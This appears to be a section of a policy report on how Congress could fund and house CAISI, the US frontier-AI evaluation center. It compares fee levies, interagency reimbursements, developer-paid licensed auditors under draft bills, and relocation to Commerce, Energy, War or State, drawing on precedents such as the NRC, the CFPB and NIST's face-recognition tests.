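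Congress still decides how much the NRC can spend. It appropriates the money, and the fees reimburse the Treasury, so the NRC's staff have little more protection in a shutdown than staff at an ordinary agency. In October 2013 the commission worked for about a week on leftover money and then furloughed more than 90 percent of its employees.

Nuclear companies have a reason to want a cheaper regulator. When a reactor closes, the owners of the remaining reactors have to cover its share of the common costs, though the 2019 law limits increases in each reactor's yearly fee. A regulator can therefore lose funding as its industry shrinks, even if its remaining work is just as hard.

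The best-known evidence that the NRC has been too lenient comes from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 the NRC let the owner postpone an inspection for several weeks. When the plant shut down, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay. The NRC's fees probably weren't the reason for that decision, because the owner owed them either way.

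Industry money has not kept the White House out either. President Trump dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

### What a small levy would raise

CAISI would need a new law to charge developers a compulsory fee and keep the money, since federal fees normally go to the Treasury's general fund. Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI's director charge such a fee to licensed auditors and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The fees could not exceed the center's costs. They would go into a separate account, and the director could spend them at any time without a further appropriation, so CAISI's staff could keep working through a government shutdown.

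The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for FY2027 to FY2029. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) compares this with a "current $15M appropriation," which includes the technology loan. The section that creates the center and its fees would expire three years after enactment. If the draft became law in early 2027, both would end in early 2030 unless a new Congress and president renewed them.

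The draft sets no rate for the fee. One way to estimate the income is to use the thresholds in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a later bill from the same two sponsors. It defines a "very large frontier developer" as a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. That minimum is an average of about $3.3 billion a year. If five companies qualified and each spent the minimum, the fee would apply to about $16.7 billion of spending a year.

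| Combined AI development spending | Levy of 0.05 percent | Levy of 0.1 percent | Levy of 0.3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16.7 billion a year (five companies at the minimum) | $8.3 million | $16.7 million | $50 million |
| $50 billion a year | $25 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| $100 billion a year | $50 million | $100 million | $300 million |

The first row is deliberately low, and the other two are illustrations. Even at that minimum, a levy of about 0.3 percent would nearly cover the $54.1 million budget for the hypothetical evaluator with 100 technical staff. If the companies spent $100 billion a year, a levy of about 0.054 percent would cover it.

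Total revenue would be a less suitable base for a levy. The draft counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so the base would include Google's advertising income. Google would then pay far more than a company that only makes AI models, although testing the two companies' models might cost the same.

A charge for each model would match costs more closely. Spread over 20 models a year, the $54.1 million comes to $2.7 million each, less than the FDA charges for a drug application. But no developer would pay for the tests of Chinese models that CAISI downloads. If eight of the 20 were such models, the developers of the other 12 would have to pay $4.5 million per model. While testing remains voluntary, the charge would also give developers a reason to submit fewer models.

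A levy would make CAISI depend on very few companies, whereas the FDA collects fees from hundreds. Developers couldn't legally refuse to pay, but they could lobby Congress to lower the fee or let it expire. OpenAI did propose a stronger CAISI in June 2026, along with a federal law that would override state rules on frontier AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). But a single federal evaluator would save OpenAI from dealing with several states, so its support doesn't show that it wants strict tests.

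### What a founding law protects

A founding law can protect an evaluator's existence, duties and access to other officials, but the evaluator's funding usually still depends on yearly appropriations, as it would under H.R. 9363.

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republican and two Democratic U.S. senators introduced in February, would place the center inside NIST by law. It would let only the center and the company itself access a company's confidential material, so the center presumably couldn't pass it to the NSA or the Pentagon without the company's consent. The section establishing the center doesn't authorize a specific sum for it.

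The draft Great American AI Act would require the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency discussion of AI policy and let the director send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. CAISI had no such right when officials decided what to do about Anthropic's models in 2026. The draft would also let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale and remove a limit of 15 such experts at NIST.

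Congress can also give an agency money outside yearly appropriations, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders' treatment of their customers. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal maximum, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. But the director has to request the money, and in February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve he would request none for the next quarter. The administration then tried to dismiss most of the staff, which led to a long court fight. That July, Congress used reconciliation to cut the maximum by almost half. A fee account for CAISI would have similar weaknesses, because a hostile director could decline to collect or spend the fees.

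### Security agencies as paying customers

A security agency could pay CAISI for particular tests without taking it over. The Economy Act of 1932 lets one federal agency order work from another if the ordering agency has money available for the purpose, decides the order is in the government's interest, and finds that a private company couldn't do the work as cheaply or conveniently. The two agencies sign an agreement describing the work, and the ordering agency pays the actual cost in advance or afterward.

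The customer's money keeps its original limits. If the Pentagon ordered tests with money that expired in September, CAISI could not save the unused part for the following year. It also couldn't add a profit to pay for other research. An order for $5 million of tests would raise CAISI's budget by half, but the Pentagon might not place another, and CAISI would then need other money to pay the people it had hired.

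NIST already does a lot of work for other agencies, which over the past decade have typically paid it roughly $100 million a year or more on top of its appropriations. For example, Homeland Security and the FBI have supported its tests of face recognition software, which used photographs from government databases.

Those tests show that an evaluator with a security customer can still publish its results and study a wide range of questions. In 2019 NIST published results for 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers. Many programs wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. This information was useful to customers, because a border officer or detective needs to know how often a match is wrong.

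NIST's work on encryption went worse. In 2006 it published a standard that included a random number generator from the NSA, and outside cryptographers soon warned that the generator's designer could have built in a secret way to predict the numbers. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had done this. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, and its outside advisers told it to hire more cryptographers so it could judge the NSA's advice for itself. NIST depended on the NSA mainly for expertise, not money. CAISI could have the same problem if a security agency both paid for a test and supplied the specialists who designed it.

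The draft Great American AI Act would create a testing program with the national laboratories and normally require the program's organizers to reimburse the laboratories for the resources used, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The secretary of commerce could waive this requirement. The laboratories may now pay for some of their work with CAISI from their own budgets, so requiring reimbursement could leave the center with less money for other tests.

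### Auditors that developers pay

Audits could move some of the cost of checking frontier models from the public budget to developers. The draft Great American AI Act would require each large frontier developer to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. At least twice a year, the auditor would check whether the developer follows its published safety plan and whether the plan is good enough. The auditor would examine risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes control.

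IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* links the idea to SB 315, an Illinois measure distinguished mainly by its independent audits, which will begin in 2028. A federal version would also license the auditors.

The draft lost the support of most Democrats because of its preemption clause, according to Transformer, and the sponsors have tried to pass its parts as separate bills. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Under this version, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, rather than CAISI, would license the auditors. Only very large developers would need a licensed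 auditor to judge whether their safety plans are adequate. Other large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own plans.

Supporters think private auditors can adapt faster than a federal regulator. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that licensing them avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. Auditors could also pay market salaries, which CAISI can't do.

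However, the developer would choose and pay the auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid the energy company's debts.

The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the companies that checked their pollution. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the payment mattered.

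The FRONTIER Act has some of these protections. A developer could not tie a compliance auditor's pay to the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. For the licensed auditors, the bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary, who could presumably add the same ban. Auditors would have to send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before officials saw the report. GAO would report every year on the auditors' independence.

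Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose their own licensed auditors. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and the government could assign the auditors, which would be closer to the Gujarat system. The act would also protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits, except those over willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. That protection might persuade more companies to become auditors, but it would remove one reason for auditors to be careful.

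The government would still need a public evaluator if it relied on audits. Before granting a license, officials would have to judge the tests and methods in each applicant's plan, which requires people who know how to test frontier models. Audit companies would compete for the same people. No client would pay these companies to test a foreign open-weight model, and few of them could test for secret nuclear knowledge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could order a new assessment to check an auditor's findings, but without government testers, the under secretary would have to rely on another private auditor.

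### Moving CAISI within Commerce

The draft Great American AI Act would take CAISI out of NIST and have the secretary of commerce appoint its director. Transformer reports that H.R. 9363 instead calls for a study of whether to move the center to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department. The study would also consider whether CAISI needs more money and legal powers. Transformer does not expect a move soon.

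As a separate agency, the center could have its own line in the spending bill, so NIST could no longer decide how much of its research money to give the center. Congress could also specify a minimum for testing. But the center would have to pay for its own lawyers, accountants and contracting staff, whom it now shares with NIST. Ten such employees at $200,000 each would take a fifth of a $10 million budget.

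The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control agency, could host CAISI because the administration wants to almost double the bureau's budget. Developers might share less with CAISI there, since the bureau could use the information to restrict their sales.

### Moving CAISI to Energy, War or State

The Department of Energy is the strongest candidate on cost among the departments outside Commerce that lawmakers have discussed as hosts, because it already has classified computers and weapons experts. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an evaluation program there for the most powerful AI systems. Developers would have to take part before releasing a system, with fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. The program would end after seven years unless Congress extended it.

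The department's research budget has been fairly safe in Congress, but money for a new unit might not be. Neither the House committee's bill nor the Senate draft for FY2027 would fully fund the department's new AI and quantum office. Even at $27 million, CAISI would account for only 0.05 percent of the department's $53.9 billion request, so officials could easily overlook it or move its money. It would also compete with the Genesis Mission's scientific work for computer time.

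The Senate's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act proposes a compromise in which CAISI would stay at NIST, while NIST and the Department of Energy would run a joint testing program that could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. CAISI would get access to expensive equipment without competing for a share of the Department of Energy's budget. The program would end after seven years.

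The Department of War has by far the most money, and the defense authorization acts would give CAISI's supporters frequent chances to update its duties. But the cuts to the department's own test office suggest the money might not reach CAISI. If the department folded the center's funding into a larger program, as it did with its clearest budget line for AI testing, Congress could no longer see what the center spent. The department's dispute with Anthropic would also make its tests of that company's models hard to trust.

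The State Department could connect CAISI with foreign evaluators, but it is the weakest option on budget grounds. It laid off more than 1,300 employees in July 2025, and the next month the administration used a pocket rescission to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The department has no laboratories like those at NIST or the Department of Energy, so CAISI would still have to buy or borrow most of what it needs for testing.
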